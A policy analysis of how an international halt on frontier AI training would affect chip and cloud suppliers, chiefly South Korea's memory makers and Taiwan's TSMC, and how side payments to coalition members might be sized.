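# Compensating coalition members for semiconductor and cloud revenue lost to an AI halt

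## What an AI halt would stop, and who sells what to frontier AI

An AI halt is an agreed stop to training AI systems above a set level of capability or computing power, while some existing and narrow AI stays in use. No halt is in force anywhere. A halt would benefit every country by lowering the risk of catastrophe from systems that nobody can control, but its economic costs would be spread much less evenly. A few companies in South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supply the machines, chips and data centres behind the most capable models, and a country that is home to one of these companies could lose a good part of its exports and tax receipts by signing. A side payment is money or another benefit that other members give such a country so that joining leaves it no worse off. The size of the payment needed depends first on which activities the halt stops.

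In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as a refusal to slow down alone. On that reading, a slowdown would depend on agreements across the industry and between governments.

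### From lithography machine to chatbot

The supply chain starts with the equipment makers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Japanese firms supply many of the other tools that a chip plant (a "fab") needs. Most of the relevant fabs belong to foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by others. The dominant foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, which has around 90 percent of the market for the advanced processors inside AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. AI chips also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data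 fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM.

Nvidia, based in California, designs most AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models. Google and Amazon also design their own. Cloud providers buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent them to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' hardware.

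EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and booked $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense. That expense equals about 55% of its revenue. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives that sum as the upper end of the company's plans, while Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two totals may cover different things, but on either one, Anthropic's suppliers have yet to receive most of the money they expect from it.

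Nvidia's revenue is the best gauge of demand, because Nvidia sits between the buyers of chips and the factories that make them. On November 17, 2026, the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, with about 93 percent from data centres (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue. This margin matters for any proposal to compensate Taiwan or South Korea, because each dollar of sales Nvidia loses would reduce sales at TSMC or SK Hynix by much less than a dollar.

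The gauge leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The gauge also doesn't show how few final customers there are. Nvidia told investors in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this company to be OpenAI.

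When a company loses revenue, the loss can hurt countries other than the one where it is headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's companies supply and which come from its territory. Switzerland's companies supply nine elements and its territory supplies one, while Vietnam's companies supply one and its territory supplies four. Lost profits and share value tend to fall on the country with the headquarters, and lost jobs and exports on the country with the factory, so a fund that looked only at company accounts would send some of its money to the wrong country.

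### Three designs, and what each does to chip sales

MIRI's draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24. The treaty would therefore immediately end frontier training, the computation that produces the most capable new AI models, except where its technical body granted carve-outs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

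To make the ban verifiable, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the field's standard unit of computing power, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small owner could make little progress in secret. Private owners would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are. They could continue inference, the running of a finished model to answer users or do work. However, if inspectors could not tell permitted work from forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

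Under Article VI of the draft, fabs could keep producing chips as long as inspectors can follow each one from the fabrication of its processor and memory to its installation. Where inspectors cannot do this, production stops until they can. Scher and colleagues also considered banning all new AI chips but decided against it because the value of chips in harmless uses would be lost. But two clauses in the same article matter a great deal to suppliers.

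Members could sell AI chips to each other with a presumption of approval, but each transfer of machines for making AI chips would need the consensus of an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China. Sales of either to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. An equipment maker would therefore lose more freedom to sell than a memory maker, even inside the coalition.

The other clause lets the Council cap the annual output of AI chips at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows a modest expansion for approved uses. Most of the money at stake probably falls under this clause. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had acquired the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled that year. About 13 million of the 20 million were therefore less than a year old. If a chip lasts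 five years, replacing a fifth of the stock annually takes 4 million, under a third of what the industry sold in 2025. The early years would need even fewer because hardly any chips would be due for replacement. The industry has been preparing for rapid growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Under MIRI's draft, the fabs would stay open and could sell other advanced chips freely within the coalition, but a strict output cap would leave them with far less AI work.

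Slow joint scaling is a much milder design. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a research group, released in July 2026, centres on a recommendation called Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and they scale up together, so that AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, describe a cap-and-trade system in computing power that holds growth to one doubling a year, and a pause in the mid-2030s once AI outdoes top human experts. Even then, the number of AI workers would double once or twice a year, and they would all need chips to run on.

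If the cap applies to the world's stock of computing power, chip makers' sales would still rise. Doubling the stock from 20 million H100-equivalents means selling another 20 million, compared with 13 million the year before. Another tripling would have required 40 million. Any loss under Plan A therefore depends on the baseline, the level of income against which it is measured. Sales would be no lower than the previous year's, so a state that used that year as the baseline would have no loss to claim, and one that still asked for compensation would be asking to be paid for growth that didn't happen.

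At the other extreme, governments would dismantle the supply chain by retiring existing AI chips and closing the plants that could replace them. Scher and colleagues see the appeal of this, because it would give others more time to intervene. A state that broke a training cap with its data centres intact might build a dangerous system quickly, whereas one that first had to rebuild the whole chain might need a decade or more. They still chose the more permissive design to keep the benefits of existing models. Dismantling would end suppliers' AI income and could also reduce their other income, since some of the same production processes make smartphone chips.

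Some advocates of dismantling want governments to buy out the companies and buy back the chips. American law already supports paying hardware owners, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Scher and colleagues mention this route for moving chips into monitored sites. The amendment would not compensate a Korean memory maker that only loses orders.

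### Why "training stops" does not mean "AI revenue stops"

Developers earn their money from inference, as customers pay for answers and finished work from existing models. Training is an expense they take on in the hope of having a better model to sell later. When a training cap took effect, existing subscriptions would continue, but developers would stop spending on research and training. That spending is revenue for every company further up the supply chain.

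Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development (R&D, which includes training) and inference, with a larger share for R&D the year before. Most of Anthropic's 2025 compute bill went to research and training. The final runs that produce finished models account for less than half of R&D computing. Most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went into experiments, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reaches the same conclusion about two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market listings. A cap on big training runs alone would spare many of those experiments, but MIRI's draft would spare few because it also restricts research towards more capable general systems.

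Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a more lopsided split, in which a developer uses 64 percent of its computing power for R&D that makes models more capable and 19 percent for serving customers. These figures come from an example disclosure, and nobody has measured them at a real company. Larsen and Dean propose capping the R&D share and moving the freed chips to other work, which in their example raises the customers' share from 19 to 51 percent. The cloud provider would still rent out every chip, but the developer would have to find buyers for 2.7 times as much inference, presumably at lower prices.

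The five largest AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent, by Epoch AI's tentative estimate. The rest probably goes to, among others, smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and the recommendation systems that choose advertisements and posts. Much of this use would count as permitted AI, meaning existing models and narrow or tool systems built for bounded tasks. If the five use a little under half, and half to two-thirds of that goes to R&D, a training cap would idle roughly a quarter to a third of the world's AI chips.

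That figure could understate or overstate the loss of chip sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry, so their share of new orders exceeds their share of the installed stock, which has probably risen since 2025. Idle chips would also compete with new ones, since a cloud provider with a third of its fleet unused has little reason to buy more. But if demand for inference kept tripling every year, customers would fill that third in under five months. Nobody knows whether demand would keep tripling with models frozen at their present level. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that even today's AI, frozen, would transform the economy on the scale of the internet over 20 years, which suggests that demand would grow for a long time, but more slowly than it has recently.

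### When a state would join

The decision of a single government comes down to a short comparison. Let B_in be the value it places on the lower risk if it joins, L the income it gives up, and S the side payment. If it stays out while others halt, it still gets some of the lower risk, B_out. It also gains sales G, because some business moves to states outside the agreement (this is leakage), and it suffers penalties P, such as sanctions or the loss of access to foreign equipment. It joins if

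B_in − L + S ≥ B_out + G − P

If B_in is 100, B_out is 90, L is 60, G is 10 and P is 20, all in the same units, then staying out is worth 90 + 10 − 20 = 80. Joining without a payment is worth 100 − 60 = 40. The payment must cover the difference, so it must be at least 40.

This is less than the 60 the state gives up. The penalties cover part of the gap, and the state's own interest in safety covers only 10 more, because a country outside the agreement gets nearly all the same safety. S does not have to be cash. Scher and colleagues, for instance, suggest security and access to AI infrastructure as rewards for joining.

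L is easy to overstate. It measures income (profits, wages and taxes), not sales. A memory maker that sells less HBM also spends less on materials and can switch some production lines to ordinary memory. L should also shrink over the years as workers and factories move to other work, so a payment that is right in the first year of a halt will probably be too large by the tenth.

B_out varies more between states than any other term. The example assumes that the halt goes ahead whether or not the state joins. That may be true for a small supplier, but if the home of TSMC or ASML stayed out, the agreement might well collapse, and staying out would then bring much less safety. If B_out is 50, the minimum payment falls to zero. The states whose membership matters most therefore have the lowest minimum payments, but they are also the best placed to demand more. The inequality gives only the lowest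 payment that a government could rationally accept, and the actual payment would depend on bargaining.

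## South Korea's memory makers

Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. In November 2026, chips made up $62.98 billion of the country's $121.64 billion in exports, or 52 percent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chip exports were 265 percent higher than a year earlier. Most of this rise seems to come from higher prices, so a halt could undo much of it even if Korean factories shipped almost as many chips as before.

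### Two companies and a national budget

SK Hynix makes little besides memory. It reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026 (SK Hynix, 2026). Revenue grew 328 percent in a year and the operating margin reached 80 percent, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

Samsung also makes phones, televisions and appliances, but they now add little to its profit. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that the chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of the group's 107.4 trillion won operating profit in the same quarter. The division's margin was 72 percent. Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) reports that expensive memory has squeezed the makers of phones, computers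 and game consoles. Cheaper memory would therefore help Samsung's phone business a little.

The headline results don't separate AI sales from the rest, and a simple split would understate the exposure because data centres' demand for HBM, server memory and storage drives has also raised prices for other buyers. About 80 trillion of SK Hynix's 105 trillion won in quarterly revenue is growth from a year earlier, which the company attributes mainly to AI. By this cruder measure, roughly three-quarters of its revenue depends on the AI boom, including revenue from buyers other than data centres.

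The Bank of Korea, the central bank, has found a similar concentration in the national figures. Four memory-related products accounted for about 77 percent of the increase in Korea's total exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). The destinations of these exports are misleading. SK Hynix's two main Korean sites sent 50 percent of their memory exports to Taiwan and 41 percent to China and Hong Kong, yet the United States provided 69 percent of the company's revenue last year, as Im (2026), in *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens*, reports. Much of the HBM that goes to Taiwan ends up in American data centres. (Both companies also run plants in China under American waivers, which is a separate exposure.)

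The government's tax revenue depends on the same two companies. In September the finance ministry forecast that tax revenue would rise from 373.9 trillion won in 2025 to 478.6 trillion in 2026, and that the combined operating profit of Samsung and SK Hynix would rise from 91 to 638 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The ministry forecast 136.4 trillion won of corporate tax for 2026. For 2027 it expects 216.7 trillion, more than it expects from income tax, according to Park's *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026). That is about 132 trillion won (nearly $100 billion) more than corporate tax raised in 2025.

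Corporate tax receipts lag profits. Korean companies usually settle the previous year's bill in March and make an interim payment in August, so the two chipmakers paid only 11.2 trillion won in the first half of 2026, while they earned 245 trillion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째*. If a halt began in January 2027, the March payment would still reflect the record profits of 2026, and the largest tax shortfall would come in 2028. The delay would give the government some time to adjust, but the government might also sign a compensation agreement before its revenue fell and later ask for more money.

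Korea could cover part of the gap itself. The boom has revived calls for a "Future Fund" to smooth tax revenue, and *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026) puts the fund's potential resources at 212.3 trillion won. That could replace the extra 132 trillion won for about a year and a half. But the government has also proposed raising its spending by 12.8 percent in 2027, with much of the money going to AI and chip infrastructure. A halt would leave it with less revenue and some facilities it no longer needed.

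A side payment should count this tax only once. Corporate tax comes out of the companies' profit, so a fund that compensated the companies for all their lost profit and the government for its lost tax would pay for the tax twice. Some of the profit belongs to foreign shareholders, and Korea doesn't lose that part.

### Why a small fall in orders could remove most of the profit

Memory makers can't raise output quickly. Jim Handy, a semiconductor analyst who founded the research firm Objective Analysis, told Lee (2026) in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* that today's output reflects demand projections from two years ago, and that those projections were too low. When demand exceeds supply, buyers bid up the price until some drop out. Makers have also moved capacity to HBM, which leaves less for ordinary DRAM, the working memory in servers, computers and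 phones. The contract price of one standard DRAM chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, according to 박 (2026) in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*.

The table shows how this affects SK Hynix's profit by comparing its latest quarter with the same quarter in the two previous years. The figures for the earlier quarters come from SK Hynix (2025). Costs are revenue minus operating profit, and all sums are in trillions of won.

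| Third quarter | Revenue | Costs | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17.6 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 40% |
| 2025 | 24.4 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 47% |
| 2026 | 104.6 | 21.3 | 83.3 | 80% |

In two years revenue rose sixfold while costs only doubled. Higher prices also accounted for most of the growth in the latest quarter. SK Hynix shipped about 10 percent more DRAM, measured by storage capacity, than in the previous quarter, but its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties, according to 董's (2026) account of its results call, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

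Memory makers spend most of a plant's cost before it opens, so it makes sense for them to keep producing as long as the price covers materials, power and labour. If AI buyers withdraw, the makers will try to sell the same chips to phone and computer companies, which will take the extra supply only at a much lower price.

Suppose AI buyers cancel a tenth of SK Hynix's sales, and the price has to fall by 40 percent, a figure assumed for illustration, before other customers take the surplus. SK Hynix would ship as much memory as before, at the same cost of 21.3 trillion won, but receive 62.8 trillion won for it, and its operating profit would halve. If the price stayed the same and the company sold a tenth less, its profit would fall by only 10 to 13 percent. An 80 percent price fall would eliminate the profit.

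The Bank of Korea has published a much milder scenario. In October it estimated that if American technology companies cut their AI spending, chip exports in 2027 could be $50 billion to $100 billion lower than forecast and economic growth about 0.4 percentage points lower. The bank called this scenario pessimistic, but *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报* (冯, 2026) reports that the bank assumed chip prices would fall by only 10 percent. Chip exports were running at about $750 billion a year in November, so a 10 percent fall in prices alone would reduce them by around $75 billion. If monthly exports fell only to their November 2025 level, Korea would lose about $46 billion a month, and its total losses would pass the bank's upper estimate in the third month.

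The 0.4 points also understate the damage a halt would do, because GDP growth excludes price changes. A memory chip that sells for half as much still counts as one chip. Korean exports doubled in dollar terms in the year to November, while third-quarter GDP was only 3.4 percent higher than a year earlier. A compensation formula tied to GDP growth would therefore miss most of Korea's loss, while one tied to the value of exports would pay too much, since exporters also have costs.

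### A shortage until 2030, or a return to 2024

Handy expects the boom to end even without a halt. The large technology companies are spending about 40 percent of their revenue on capital investment, he told Lee, and they can keep this up only if demand for AI grows fast enough to justify it. He doesn't think it is growing that fast. Once their spending slows, he expects memory prices to collapse and eventually return to 2024 levels. If this cycle follows earlier ones, gross margins could fall from above 80 percent to near zero within about two quarters.

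SK Hynix would still be profitable if market conditions returned to those of 2024. In the third quarter of that year it earned 7.0 trillion won, 92 percent less than it earns now, at a margin of 40 percent. Its margins would approach zero only if prices fell below their 2024 level for a while, or if costs rose so much that 2024 prices no longer covered them. The company could survive some bad quarters, because at the end of September it held 98.7 trillion won more in cash than it owed in debt. The risk to its survival is therefore a weak argument for compensation. The very large income that the Korean government would give up by signing is a stronger one.

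SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Advanced memory is getting harder to make, and new plants take years to build. The company told investors that customers want more than twice as much as it can supply. In July, the Bank of Korea also dismissed fears that the chip cycle had peaked and pointed to how slowly supply is growing, according to The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026). Investors have become less sure, and both companies' shares lost about a third of their value in the three months to November 20.

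The shortage would soften the effect of some halts. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a training cap might idle a quarter to a third of the world's AI chips. If customers want twice the available memory and a third of those orders disappear, demand is still a third higher than supply. However, buyers in a shortage often order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it, and they would cancel the excess first. A strict output cap that held AI chip production below a third of its 2025 level would almost certainly turn the shortage into a glut.

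Even slow joint scaling, under which chip sales keep growing, could hurt Korea. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and significantly more in 2027. It is building for faster growth than a cap on computing power would allow, so prices could fall even as more chips were sold. The Korean government could then show a real loss despite record shipments.

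Handy and SK Hynix disagree about demand and supply, so their forecasts give a compensation fund different baselines for what the companies would have earned without a halt. Suppose a halt at the start of 2027 returned the two companies' profits from the 638 trillion won expected for 2026 to the 91 trillion of 2025. They would lose 547 trillion won a year, or about $400 billion. If the boom would otherwise have lasted through 2030, the loss would total $1.6 trillion over four years. If prices would have collapsed at the end of 2027 even without a halt, the companies would lose only one year's worth. After a halt nobody could observe which forecast was right, and Korea would have good reason to favor SK Hynix's while the states paying into the fund favored Handy's.

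### The market reaction of September 2026

Investors sold chip shares in response to Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development in September 2026. Samsung fell by 4.1 percent, SK Hynix by 6.4 percent and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC by 1.2 percent, according to 박 (2026), in *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라*. But an industry official told 박 that memory customers kept asking for more supply and showed no sign of cutting orders. Bank of America called the episode "noise" compared with the long-term trend in AI investment.

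The order of the three falls fits the account of memory pricing above. SK Hynix depends almost entirely on memory and fell the most, while TSMC, which makes processors for many kinds of customers, fell the least. But this evidence covers only three companies on one day. A proper test would subtract the whole market's movement and compare the result with the shares' usual swings, which were large in 2026. September's falls were unremarkable compared with those of July 28, when worries about Nvidia's financing and Chinese competition pushed Samsung down by as much as 9.5 percent and SK Hynix by as much as 10.9 percent during trading, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026).

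We also can't infer from these falls how much a halt would cost. A share price moves by roughly the change in the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. A drop of 6.4 percent could therefore reflect an 8-point rise in the probability of a halt that would destroy 80 percent of SK Hynix's value, or a 64-point rise in the probability of a slowdown that would destroy 10 percent. Investors had good reasons to think a real halt unlikely. President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, and Bank of America described the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer a slower pace but none wants to slow down first.

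The steady orders are weak evidence too. No government had banned anything, so a buyer who cut its orders would only have lost its place in the queue. Contract prices for DRAM kept rising through September and October, which shows that a public appeal for restraint doesn't reduce demand for memory. Orders could be very different after a binding treaty, though some would survive, since a company that slows its training may still need more memory for inference.

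### Who pays when the contracts outlast the boom

A long-term supply agreement is a multi-year contract in which a buyer commits to volumes or minimum payments. Memory makers have signed many during the shortage. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that these agreements are replacing the industry's boom-and-bust pattern, at least for now. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. They usually run for five years, with an agreed price range and deposits to ensure that customers follow through with orders. Samsung said in July that it planned to sell 60 to 70 percent of its memory capacity through such agreements.

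These contracts would move part of the loss onto the buyers. Suppose a maker sells its output at 100 per unit, half of it under contracts with a minimum price of 60. If a halt pushes the market price down to 30, the maker receives 60 per unit for the contracted half and 30 for the rest, an average of 45. The contracts reduce its average loss per unit from 70 to 55, and the buyers bear the other 15. The maker still bears most of the loss in this example because half its output has no protection and the minimum price is well below the boom price.

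Micron, the American memory maker, has disclosed the clearest figure. It has 16 such agreements running to 2030, and 14 of them guarantee about $100 billion of minimum revenue over their terms, 박 reports. Nvidia's deal with SK Hynix is "potentially" worth up to $500 billion, according to TrendForce, but that maximum guarantees no revenue in a halt. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out until 2029, but this includes demand from customers who are still negotiating and could decide not to buy.

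The nationality of the buyers matters for an international fund. When an American cloud provider pays SK Hynix rather than Micron for memory it no longer needs, the money goes to South Korea instead of staying in the United States. This works much as a side payment would, but no government has to vote for it. The more of these contracts survive a halt, the smaller the public payment Korea needs.

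It is uncertain whether the memory contracts would survive a halt. On its October call, SK Hynix described price ranges and deposits but no terms for a government ban on the customer's intended use of the memory. English courts dealt with a similar problem after Edward VII fell ill in 1902 and postponed his coronation. In *Krell v Henry*, the Court of Appeal excused a man from paying the balance on rooms he had rented to watch the coronation procession, because the procession was the whole point of the contract. In *Herne Bay Steam Boat v Hutton*, another man had hired a boat to watch the King review the fleet and to cruise around it. The same court held him to the contract because, although the review didn't take place, the ships were still there to see.

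A ban on frontier training looks more like the second case. The buyer could still lawfully own the memory and use it for inference, and a purchase that has become unprofitable is usually still binding. An output cap would give buyers a better excuse. If Nvidia may build only a third as many AI chips, it has no lawful use for most of the HBM it ordered, and if the treaty forbids the delivery itself, a court would probably release both sides. The outcome may differ under Korean or American law, and many contracts have their own clauses on government action. The states that draft a halt could settle the question in their implementing laws. If they cancelled the contracts to protect the cloud providers, they would shift the loss back to Korea, which would then want more compensation for signing.

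A valid contract also needs a buyer who can pay. The industry has discussed whether Samsung and SK Hynix should help finance their AI customers. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) warns that this could expose the chipmakers to their customers' investment risks. If a Korean chipmaker lent a data-centre company money to buy memory and a halt then bankrupted that company, the chipmaker would lose the loan as well as the later orders.

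## Taiwan's foundries and the Dutch and Japanese equipment makers

South Korea's export boom comes mainly from higher memory prices, while Taiwan's comes more from higher output. TSMC makes the processors in most AI chips, and other Taiwanese companies assemble the servers that hold them. Taiwan's statistics agency expects inflation-adjusted GDP to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). Korea's GDP is growing about a quarter as fast. A halt could therefore idle a larger share of Taiwan's economy than of Korea's, and it might also weaken one reason for other countries to defend the island.

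### How much of TSMC's income depends on AI

TSMC's revenue was $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026) and $40.2 billion in the second (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It rose to $46.7 billion in the third, and the company expects $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in the fourth (张, *台积电法说会*). The midpoint of that forecast would bring revenue for the year to about $176 billion, 44 percent more than in 2025. In October alone, TSMC took in NT$586.9 billion (about $18 billion), its highest monthly revenue ever (黄, *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, 2026).

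TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 percent in the third quarter, compared with 80 percent at SK Hynix. The company faces less competition than the memory makers but has raised its prices much less. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, told analysts in July that he was jealous of the memory makers' 86 percent gross margin. He added that TSMC doesn't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive it.

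This restraint would soften a halt's effect on TSMC, since its prices have less far to fall. Suppose three-quarters of its costs are fixed. If customers cancelled a tenth of their orders and prices held, its operating profit would fall by about 15 percent. In the earlier example, cancellations on the same scale halved SK Hynix's profit.

The share of TSMC's revenue that comes from AI depends on what counts as AI. TSMC's high-performance computing (HPC) category made up 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter and about 80 percent of the growth since the second quarter. But HPC also includes processors for personal computers, ordinary servers and network equipment. TSMC said in January that AI accelerators, a much narrower category, made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. It expected revenue from accelerators to grow by a mid- to high-50s percentage each year, which would make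 it about a fifth of total revenue in 2026.

The true share is probably well above a fifth. In July Wei said AI growth was stronger than the January forecast, but he declined to give a new number. He also said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, need many more ordinary processors (CPUs) in AI data centres. Almost all CPU suppliers are TSMC customers, he added, although Intel makes most of its own.

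The narrow category is still useful for a lower estimate. A strict output cap might hold AI chip production to less than a third of its 2025 level. TSMC's accelerator revenue would then fall from about $35 billion to about $7 billion, a loss equal to 16 percent of its total sales.

### Plants for a boom that might stop

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new plants and equipment in 2026. It is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad. It expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, in 2027. It recently added another 3-nanometre plant to its plans for the southern city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. It has announced investments totalling $265 billion in Arizona and is now looking at sites in Texas.

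Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, although he doesn't rule out a dip before then. He is also wary of his customers' combined forecasts, saying that he believes each customer individually but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore sends its own staff to check whether American data centres are on schedule and have enough power. These checks guard against customers ordering too much, but not against demand lost to a treaty.

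A halt would leave TSMC with some buildings it didn't need, but it wouldn't endanger the company. At the end of September, TSMC held NT$4 trillion (about $126 billion) in cash and securities. Its operations generated about NT$920 billion of cash in the third quarter, and it spent NT$443 billion of that on plants and equipment. If TSMC stopped expanding, its suppliers would lose most of that NT$443 billion in revenue, and TSMC would keep the cash.

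Coalition members might also disagree about which plants to cancel. TSMC's foreign plants cost more to run and will reduce its gross margin by close to two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in the following years. TSMC would therefore have a financial reason to cut its American projects before its Taiwanese ones, while the American government would want the Taiwanese ones cut first. Since Wei has given no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion of Arizona spending, TSMC could slow it down without formally breaking a promise.

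### Exports that include other countries' work

Taiwan exported a record $96.76 billion of goods in October 2026, and two technology categories made up 83 percent of that, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Computing, communication and audiovisual products, which include servers, came to $47.6 billion. Electronic components, nearly all of them chips, came to $32.7 billion. The United States took 34 percent of the exports, and the total for 2026 should exceed $900 billion, according to 何's *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (2026).

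These figures greatly overstate what Taiwan would lose. Its imports rose 75 percent in the year to October, faster than its exports, and the trade surplus was $27.9 billion. Companies such as Foxconn build servers from expensive parts, many foreign, and keep only a few cents of each dollar of sales as profit. If server exports fell by $20 billion a month, imports of parts would fall too.

A fund that paid each country for its lost exports would pay for some goods twice. A memory stack that SK Hynix sends to Taiwan counts as a Korean export, then counts again when Taiwan exports the chip or server that contains it. The fund would need to compare value added instead, which is the value of a country's output minus the cost of the materials and parts its companies bought.

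GDP is a better guide for Taiwan than exports because it measures value added. Cedar News' *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth projection to 13.28% on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that the economy grew by 8.76 percent in 2025, which together with the 2026 forecast makes 23 percent in two years. If we assume for illustration that Taiwan would have grown by 3 percent a year without the boom, a full return to that path would reduce GDP by about 14 percent. The damage would be uneven, because the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research found that the gains have gone mainly to AI-related suppliers (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026).

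Official forecasts would make a poor baseline for Taiwan's compensation. The statistics agency expects growth of 6.51 percent in 2027, but it raised its 2026 forecast by 2.23 percentage points between August and November. In an economy of roughly $1 trillion, that revision amounts to over $20 billion a year. The compensation could therefore depend heavily on the month negotiators set the baseline.

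### Moving the factories to phones and cars

AI processors and phone processors of the same generation are made on largely the same machines, mainly with different masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. TSMC can also move capacity between generations. It is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, and it shifts work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. Most of its chip plants could therefore switch to other products if there were enough buyers.

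Other customers probably wouldn't replace the lost orders. If a halt removed a third of TSMC's HPC orders, the company would lose $10.6 billion a quarter. Phone chips brought in about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, so phone makers would have to roughly double their purchases to fill the gap. Chips for cars brought in less than $2 billion. Many of those are older-generation chips, and the plants that make them have spare capacity of their own. Wei said in July that demand for older-generation chips was not that strong outside areas such as power management and image sensors.

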